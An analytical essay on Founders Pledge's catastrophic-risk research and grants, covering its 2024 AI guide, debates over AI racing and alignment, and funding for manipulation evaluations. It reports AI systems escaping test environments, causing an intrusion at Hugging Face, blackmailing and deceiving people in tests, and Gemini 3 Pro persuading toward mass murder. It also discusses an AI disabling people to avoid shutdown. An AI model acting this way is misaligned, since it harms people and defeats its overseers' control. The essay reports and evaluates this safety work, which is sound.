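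Soviet leaders may have signed the treaty for other reasons. American officials made the same case against missile defence to them directly, and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wanted an arms control success to improve relations. If his advisers already doubted that missile defence would work, he gave up little by signing. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, whose book *Unarmed Forces* is the main history of these contacts, thinks the scientists' influence was decisive. His reading of the incomplete record is reasonable, but the other explanation is about as plausible. Yang goes further than the evidence allows when she writes that the conferences "led to" the treaty.

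Pugwash is also famous because it seems to have worked, so it is better evidence of what Track II talks can achieve at their best than of what they usually achieve. That may be enough for hits-based giving, but the Soviet delegates had unusually good access to their leaders. Ruhl suggests that China's centralised system, modelled on the Soviet one, might be open to the same kind of influence, but regards this as a major uncertainty.

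### The 2024 guide to advanced AI

In June 2024, Founders Pledge published a guide to AI that discusses both companies and governments, as a 140-page technical report and a shorter version for donors. Tom Barnes, who wrote it, had spent part of that year on secondment to the British government as an expert on AI policy, and left convinced that governments weren't prepared. In *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI*, Barnes expected general, highly capable AI within "the next couple of decades", and possibly within a few years.

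Barnes argues that AI companies keep the profits from powerful systems while society bears most of the harm if something goes wrong, much as a chemical company profits from a factory that pollutes a river. He adds that competition pushes even well-meaning companies to spend less on safety. In his view, governments ought to correct this, but they lack staff and expertise, and the companies they regulate may come to influence them. He concludes that philanthropists should step in.

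Founders Pledge often uses spending to illustrate the gap. Yang writes that for every $1 spent on making AI safe in 2023, $250 went into making it more powerful. She starts from $45 billion of investment in AI by late September and adds $15 billion for the rest of the year. At her ratio, that $60 billion implies about $240 million for safety, but she gives no source for safety spending. She also mentions a smaller figure for generative AI, which would imply even less spending on safety. Spending on safety and spending on capabilities also overlap. As Ruhl points out, training a model on human feedback makes it both safer and more useful. The ratio is good evidence of a large gap, but the exact number is unreliable.

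Barnes set four priorities, and matched each with a charity he had evaluated:

- Resilience means preparing for the failure of other safeguards. Passages from the guide quoted on the EA Forum propose emergency plans for dangerous AI systems, similar to those for pandemics, and reliable ways to shut such systems down.
- Government capacity means giving public bodies the people and knowledge to regulate AI.
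- Coordination means getting the major players to agree on limits, which is where the Track II talks fit in.
- Technical safety means research on making AI systems do what their developers intend.

The early end of Barnes's forecast has held up better than the late end. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter saying those companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research" (quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post on the newsletter thezvi). The letter also says the world still lacks the tools to slow progress deliberately. Barnes's guide was right about that weakness too, though others also pointed it out.

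### Three objections

Matthew Barnett challenged the guide in comments on Barnes's *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Effective Altruism Forum post that announced it. He first disputed the comparison with pollution. He argued that if AI could kill everyone, it could kill the people who build it, so rational, fully informed developers would have no clear reason to race. He thinks the real problem is that nobody can predict AI's long-term effects, which would call for more research rather than the taxes or regulation used to address pollution.

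However, a company that shares a risk bears only part of it. Suppose a company values winning the race at 100 and its own survival at 1,000. Cutting corners raises its chance of winning by 30 percentage points, an expected gain of 30, and the chance of catastrophe by one point, an expected loss of 10, so the company gains 20 overall. If everyone else's survival is worth 1,000,000 on the same scale, their expected loss is 10,000. These numbers are invented, but a fully informed company could endanger itself in this way and still be acting rationally. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) makes the same point about countries, whose individually rational decisions "can be collectively catastrophic".

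Barnett is right that a race doesn't follow automatically. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models countries that can deploy a technology before they have learned to make it safe. If the two sides are only moderately hostile, or the trailing country isn't very capable, that country holds back unless it catches up.

Events since 2024 mostly support Barnes on competition. The employees' letter describes intense pressure on companies and countries not to slow down alone, and experts told Fortune (2026) that no single company could credibly do so. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covers an index showing that companies have backed away from earlier commitments, though the institute behind it has long campaigned for tougher action. None of this rules out Barnett's explanation, since companies can be both under pressure and mistaken about the danger.

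Barnett also rejected the guide's claim that developers must get alignment right "on the first try". Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Barnes reasoned that people would shut down a misaligned system if they could, so the system would try to disable them first. Barnett replied that the first general systems would be too weak to disable people. He argued that abilities were growing step by step, so developers would have many chances to learn from mistakes before any system could overpower humanity.

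Lessons from weak systems may not apply to stronger ones. A system that people can easily shut down has good reason to behave well, so its good behaviour reveals little about what it would do if they couldn't shut it down. Developers also need time between attempts, and automated research could leave them less. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that solving alignment would remove only one of several catastrophic risks, since people could still misuse a system that does what it is told.

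So far there have been many tries, as Barnett expected. OpenAI has admitted that two of its models escaped from their testing environment, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*. OpenAI also traced an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to its own internal testing. Hugging Face contained the damage, so people got another chance. But Fortune reports that Hugging Face contained it days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its testing, which is a poor sign for a safety strategy that depends on developers noticing their mistakes.

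Barnett's last objection concerned how an AI with its own goals would pursue them. The full guide lists hacking, manipulation and siphoning money from financial markets. Barnett pointed out that people also want money and power, and usually get them through work, trade and the courts because crime is harder and riskier. AI systems might do the same, and law enforcement could use AI to keep up with them. He also doubted that models such as GPT-5 or GPT-6 would develop a wish for resources or survival unless someone trained them to.

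People obey the law partly because others can catch and punish them. If the penalty is equivalent to losing $10 million, stealing $1 million is a bad bet with a 50% chance of being caught but a good one with a 5% chance. An AI system much more capable than the police might face odds closer to 5%. Barnett answers that law enforcement would improve too, but this works only if the AI systems helping the police are trustworthy.

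The evidence since then is mixed. According to Axios, the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who sits on the index's expert panel, said in July 2026 that models were blackmailing and deceiving people in tests. Such tests show that models can choose harmful methods, but developers often design the tests to encourage those methods. The Hugging Face intrusion happened outside a test environment and was serious enough that the company reported it to law enforcement. It is evidence against the idea that AI systems will keep to lawful methods by default, but it doesn't show that any model wanted power or survival for its own sake.

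## What it has recommended and funded

Founders Pledge's research can lead to a grant in three ways. Staff can recommend charities to members, who decide whether to give. They can find and evaluate a project that an outside donor then pays for directly, which is called an advised grant. They can also make grants from the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund (GCR Fund), which anyone can donate to and which is the only one of the three where staff control the money directly.

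### AI charities recommended to members

With the 2024 guide to advanced AI, Barnes recommended one charity for each of his four priorities:

- The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, for resilience, is a British think tank that works with senior officials on AI and biosecurity.
- The Institute for Law and AI, for government capacity, researches the legal questions that AI raises.
- The Effective Institutions Project, for coordination, tries to influence AI companies, governments and large donors.
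- FAR.AI, for technical safety, tests advanced models for dangerous behaviour and researches ways to make them more trustworthy.

Founders Pledge's recommendations of groups like the Effective Institutions Project rest heavily on what those groups might achieve. *Effective Institutions Project's work on AI governance* repeats the project's own expectation that many of the lasting rules for AI would take shape within a few years. The Founders Pledge researchers thought that cheaper computing and leaked models were increasing the number of institutions that mattered. The project introduces AI companies to safety researchers, commissions reports on bodies such as the US National Security Council, and advises donors. As far as the researchers knew, nobody else was trying to bring large mainstream donors into the field. One of the project's workshops drew funders who planned to give away hundreds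 of millions of dollars in 2024, but their attendance doesn't show that the workshop changed their giving.

After the guide, Founders Pledge made three more recommendations in 2024: the Horizon Institute for Public Service in June, the Center for Responsible Innovation in November, and a project on detecting AI threats at the Center for a New American Security in December. Its *Research database* lists all seven as active, along with two earlier recommendations, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2020) and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (2022). The listing includes an appeal over the suspension of foreign aid, which suggests it dates from 2025, so some labels may be out of date. Founders Pledge still backs FAR.AI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, having given both new money in 2026.

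### One fund to spend and one to save

Founders Pledge launched the GCR Fund in 2022 to work on war between great powers, nuclear weapons, AI and biological threats. Founders Pledge pays the management costs, so all of each donation is available for grants.

By the end of 2025, the GCR Fund had received $10.9 million and granted $3.6 million, according to Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report* on the fund. It had $7.5 million in hand on 3 December. Founders Pledge explains that a lot of money came in late that year and that it has to balance quick responses to crises against longer-term work. It plans to spend most of the remaining money "in the coming quarters".

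The accounts support the first part of that explanation. Donors gave $8.3 million in 2025, three quarters of everything the fund had ever received. Subtracting the 2025 figures from the totals leaves $2.7 million received and $1.9 million granted in earlier years, so the fund began 2025 with only about $800,000. However, Founders Pledge's earlier *Reducing global risks* covers the programme up to 2024 and reports $5.1 million received and $2.1 million granted, which would leave $3 million. Some of the difference may be early 2025 donations, or money from co-funders that only one of the counts includes.

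The Patient Philanthropy Fund, by contrast, deliberately holds money back. Founders Pledge's *Maximize Your Impact This Giving Season* presents the two funds as a hedge between "urgent" and "patient" giving, and advises donors unsure about timing to use both.

The patient fund started in 2021 with $1 million and a goal of reaching $100 million within ten years, according to the EA Forum entry. That would take growth of about 58% a year. The fund probably added far less money in 2025 than the goal requires. Founders Pledge's *Reducing global catastrophic risks* reports $10.8 million in contributions to the whole programme that year, including both funds and direct gifts to recommended charities. The GCR Fund received $8.3 million of that, which leaves at most about $2.5 million for the patient fund.

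### The ten grants of 2025

The GCR Fund made ten grants in 2025, worth $1.68 million:

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose | AI a main subject? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Nonproliferation Studies and American Enterprise Institute | $400,000 | Ending a nuclear war once it has begun | No |
| Pacific Forum | $250,000 | US–China–Russia talks on nuclear weapons and strategy | No |
| Center for a New American Security | $250,000 | Talks on AI policy with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | Yes |
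| INHR | $200,000 | US–China talks on advanced AI and biosecurity | Yes |
| Institute for Progress | $150,000 | US government expertise on AI and biosecurity | Yes |
| Institute for Security and Technology | $140,000 | Planning US–China talks on very advanced AI | Yes |
| Tarbell Center | $100,000 | Independent journalism about AI | Yes |
| Arms Control Negotiation Academy | $100,000 | Teaching arms control experts about AI | Yes |
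| Brookings and Hoover institutions | $50,000 | Briefing officials on US–China AI talks | Yes |
| Inter Mediate | $40,000 | Private talks between nuclear powers | No |

AI was a main subject of seven grants worth $990,000, or 59% of the money. The share rises to 83% with the nuclear war project included, which also covers the possible effects of AI agents and AI-assisted negotiation. More than half of the money went to unofficial talks, in line with the research on great-power rivalry. None went to technical research on making AI systems safe.

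Staff sometimes go far in shaping a grant, as they did with the $400,000 project. Most work on nuclear risk aims to prevent war, but Christian Ruhl's research for Founders Pledge looked at what happens "right of boom", after the first weapon has exploded. He worried that a limited exchange could grow into a full-scale war because nobody had prepared a way to stop it. Founders Pledge developed the proposal with Jeffrey Lewis of the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, who works on the project with Kori Schake of the American Enterprise Institute. They study how enemies could negotiate peace after nuclear attacks on cities, and try to get policymakers to plan for it.

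An example with invented numbers shows why work on limiting escalation might be worth funding. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a limited nuclear exchange in the next decade, and half of such exchanges lead to full-scale war. The chance of full-scale war is then 0.5%. Cutting the risk of escalation from 50% to 45% lowers it to 0.45%, as does cutting the chance of a first exchange from 1% to 0.9%. If prevention already gets most of the money, the escalation work may be cheaper. But leaders who believe they can stop a nuclear war may be more willing to risk one. In this example, a rise in the chance of a first exchange from 1% to about 1.11% would cancel the benefit.

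Founders Pledge reports that the grant brought experts together to explore these options. It doesn't report any government changing its plans, and the project may be too new for that. A list of grants is good evidence of what Founders Pledge spent and which problems it chose, but it can't show how much any risk fell.

The same caution applies to a bigger success that Founders Pledge describes from 2024. Six members and the GCR Fund had put $550,000 into launching Global Shield, an advocacy group that held a summit on catastrophic risk with members of Congress that September. The research organisation RAND later published its assessment of such risks, but the timing alone doesn't mean the summit influenced it. Founders Pledge also says Global Shield worked with Congress to require a review of the government's plans for operating through a disaster. This result is more direct, though people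 in Congress presumably wanted the review too.

### Larger grants with other people's money

Outside donors have paid for much larger grants than the GCR Fund has made itself. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* page lists $3 million in October 2023 to launch a new organisation and $2.5 million in January 2024 for "Averting Armageddon", a project at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. With $200,000 for Pacific Forum's US–China nuclear talks, the grants made on Founders Pledge's advice total $5.7 million, while the fund had granted $3.6 million of its own money by the end of 2025. The staff's research may therefore have more effect through a few rich donors than through the public fund, although some of those donors might have found the projects anyway.

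Other grants combine the two kinds of money. In 2024, Founders Pledge worked with the US National Academy of Sciences to design a forum called the Conclave on Great Powers and Extreme Risks, which received a $429,000 grant. Policymakers had complained that groups were running unofficial talks without knowing about each other's work, so the Conclave brings the groups together twice a year. Founders Pledge also coordinated $300,000 from the fund and a group of donors for the Carnegie Endowment's work on US–China competition over AI.

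In 2025, Founders Pledge co-founded the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, a group of funders that review proposals together and share the cost of projects too large for one of them. The consortium received nearly 500 applications for its first round and chose 12 projects worth $5.44 million. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) lists Founders Pledge as a supporter of only one, Inter Mediate's $440,000 project. Founders Pledge paid $40,000 of that, less than 1% of the round. It may have contributed more by helping to set up the consortium and judge the proposals.

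### The frontier AI grants of 2026

The focus shifted in the first half of 2026 from talks between countries to the testing of AI models. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants worth about $1.16 million. Members and other donors in its community supplied $200,000 of this, and the rest appears to have come from the GCR Fund:

- FAR.AI ($500,000) is developing tests of whether models manipulate people. The EU's AI Office has the power to enforce rules on this risk but too few staff to design all the tests itself.
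- Apart Research ($200,000) is running a six-month task force on the same problem, to give the AI Office measurements it can act on.
- The EvalEval Coalition ($63,000) has written a common format for test results, because the same model can get different scores on the same test under different conditions. The money pays for a public dashboard where policymakers can compare results.
- The Centre for Long-Term Resilience ($100,000) is using polling and press work to defend Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models before release. Founders Pledge feared that weak political support could lead to cuts.
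- Future Matters ($301,600) coordinates about 130 organisations working on AI policy and biosecurity. Many of them had responded separately to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that can break into computer networks on its own. Founders Pledge wants them to share information and avoid duplicating work next time.

Work on manipulation received $700,000, or 60% of the total, even though Founders Pledge introduces the grants by citing the dangers of cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI systems escaping human control. It argues that manipulation gets less attention. Google was the only major AI company whose safety framework tracked it as a separate capability, and the danger could grow as people rely on AI for more decisions. These are reasonable grounds for considering manipulation neglected, but it is less clear how a persuasive chatbot would kill hundreds of millions of people than how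 a biological weapon would.

### What happened to Gemini

Founders Pledge cites FAR.AI's effect on Google's Gemini models as evidence for the largest grant. It writes that after FAR.AI reported its results, Google built its own manipulation tests and cut Gemini's compliance on extreme topics by over 50 percentage points.

The 50-point figure comes from *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025). The paper's test covers 600 statements, from "cake is better than pie" to encouragement to kidnap people for ransom. The model being tested tries to persuade a second AI system, which plays a user with its own opinion, and a third judges whether the first tried to persuade. The test measures a model's willingness to persuade, not whether real people would change their minds. The team told Google about its results and later found that a new version of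 Gemini 2.5 was at least 50 points less willing than earlier versions to argue for extreme acts.

The improvement didn't last. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, February 2026) reported that Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request on clearly harmful topics, including mass murder and human trafficking, while the older Gemini 2.5 Pro had complied with 35%. Gemini 3 Pro still complied with 75% when the researchers removed two sentences from the prompt that might have encouraged it, and with about 25% when they let it reason for longer. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 stayed below 10%. Over the previous year, Gemini's results had varied between releases with no clear trend.

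Founders Pledge published its account months after this retest but left out the reversal. Its claim is accurate for one version of Gemini but misleading as evidence of lasting change. The reversal may strengthen the case for the grant, since it shows that outsiders need to keep testing new models. It also shows that a safety framework that tracks manipulation doesn't guarantee a well-behaved model.

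### What the EU AI Office has done since August

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff, which supports Founders Pledge's claim that the office needs outside help. But FAR.AI already had work from the office. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI Staff, 2026) announced in February that FAR.AI would lead a three-year project on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and be a subcontractor on manipulation. Some of the manipulation work might therefore have gone ahead without the grant, perhaps more slowly.

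The European Commission's AI Office sent AI companies its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November, the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents and reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also covers an open letter urging EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines.

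None of these public steps involved the manipulation tests that Founders Pledge funded. This is only weak evidence that the office isn't using them, because the European Commission describes private "technical compliance dialogues" with companies as its preferred first tool. Founders Pledge wanted the measurements ready before August so that the office could act on them, but four months later there is no public sign that it has.

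### Speed, independence and neglected gaps

In Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program*, staff say they "move faster than the largest funders can" and pay for work that those funders are too slow or too politically constrained to support. The 2026 grants are a better test of the claim to speed than the unspent balance, because so much of that money had only just arrived. The GCR Fund provided at most about $965,000 of the five AI grants, or 13% of its December balance. At that rate it would need almost four years to spend the money, though any grants for nuclear or biological risks would shorten this.

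According to the grant list, the fund paid FAR.AI and Apart Research in June, less than nine weeks before the August deadline and four months after FAR.AI announced its EU work. Apart Research's task force was supposed to run for six months before the same deadline, so it must have started with other money or on the promise of a grant. Speed is not unusual among smaller funders. Longview Philanthropy, which also runs a pooled fund for catastrophic risks, says it can act on urgent opportunities "within days".

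The GCR Fund is much smaller than the main AI safety funders. By rough estimates, Coefficient Giving granted $400 million in the field in 2025, Longview $60 million and the Survival and Flourishing Fund $35 million. The GCR Fund's seven AI grants that year totaled less than Coefficient Giving gives to AI safety in an average day. A fund that small can still be useful if it finds good projects that the others miss.

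The best case for that is unofficial diplomacy. Founders Pledge estimates that philanthropists together spend only $1 million to $4 million a year on such programmes involving the United States. In 2025, the GCR Fund gave about $680,000 to talks between rival powers, which would be 17% to 68% of that total. If the estimate is right, a single grant can make a large difference to the field. FAR.AI is much harder to call neglected, since it had already announced in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that it had raised over $30 million. The new grant is less than 2% of that sum, although FAR.AI may have had other plans for that money.

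Founders Pledge's claim to be independent of Coefficient Giving is partly true. It chooses its own grants and raises most of its money elsewhere, but Coefficient Giving has helped pay its running costs and works with it on biosecurity. A separate decision-maker is useful when Coefficient Giving misses something, but less so if both rely on the same experts and make the same mistakes.

Changes in leadership may also have slowed the programme. Ruhl co-led the GCR Fund in 2025 and for part of 2026. Libbie Prescott, a molecular biologist and former US diplomat, joined as head of the wider programme and signed its report on 2025. The programme's page now lists Matt Lerner as its lead. Founders Pledge hasn't published exact dates for these changes, and Ruhl's and Prescott's roles may have overlapped, so the programme may not have had three successive leaders within a single year. Lerner has run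 the whole research team since 2021, which should provide some continuity. But repeated changes in who runs the grants make it harder to provide the long-term support that Ruhl recommended for unofficial talks.
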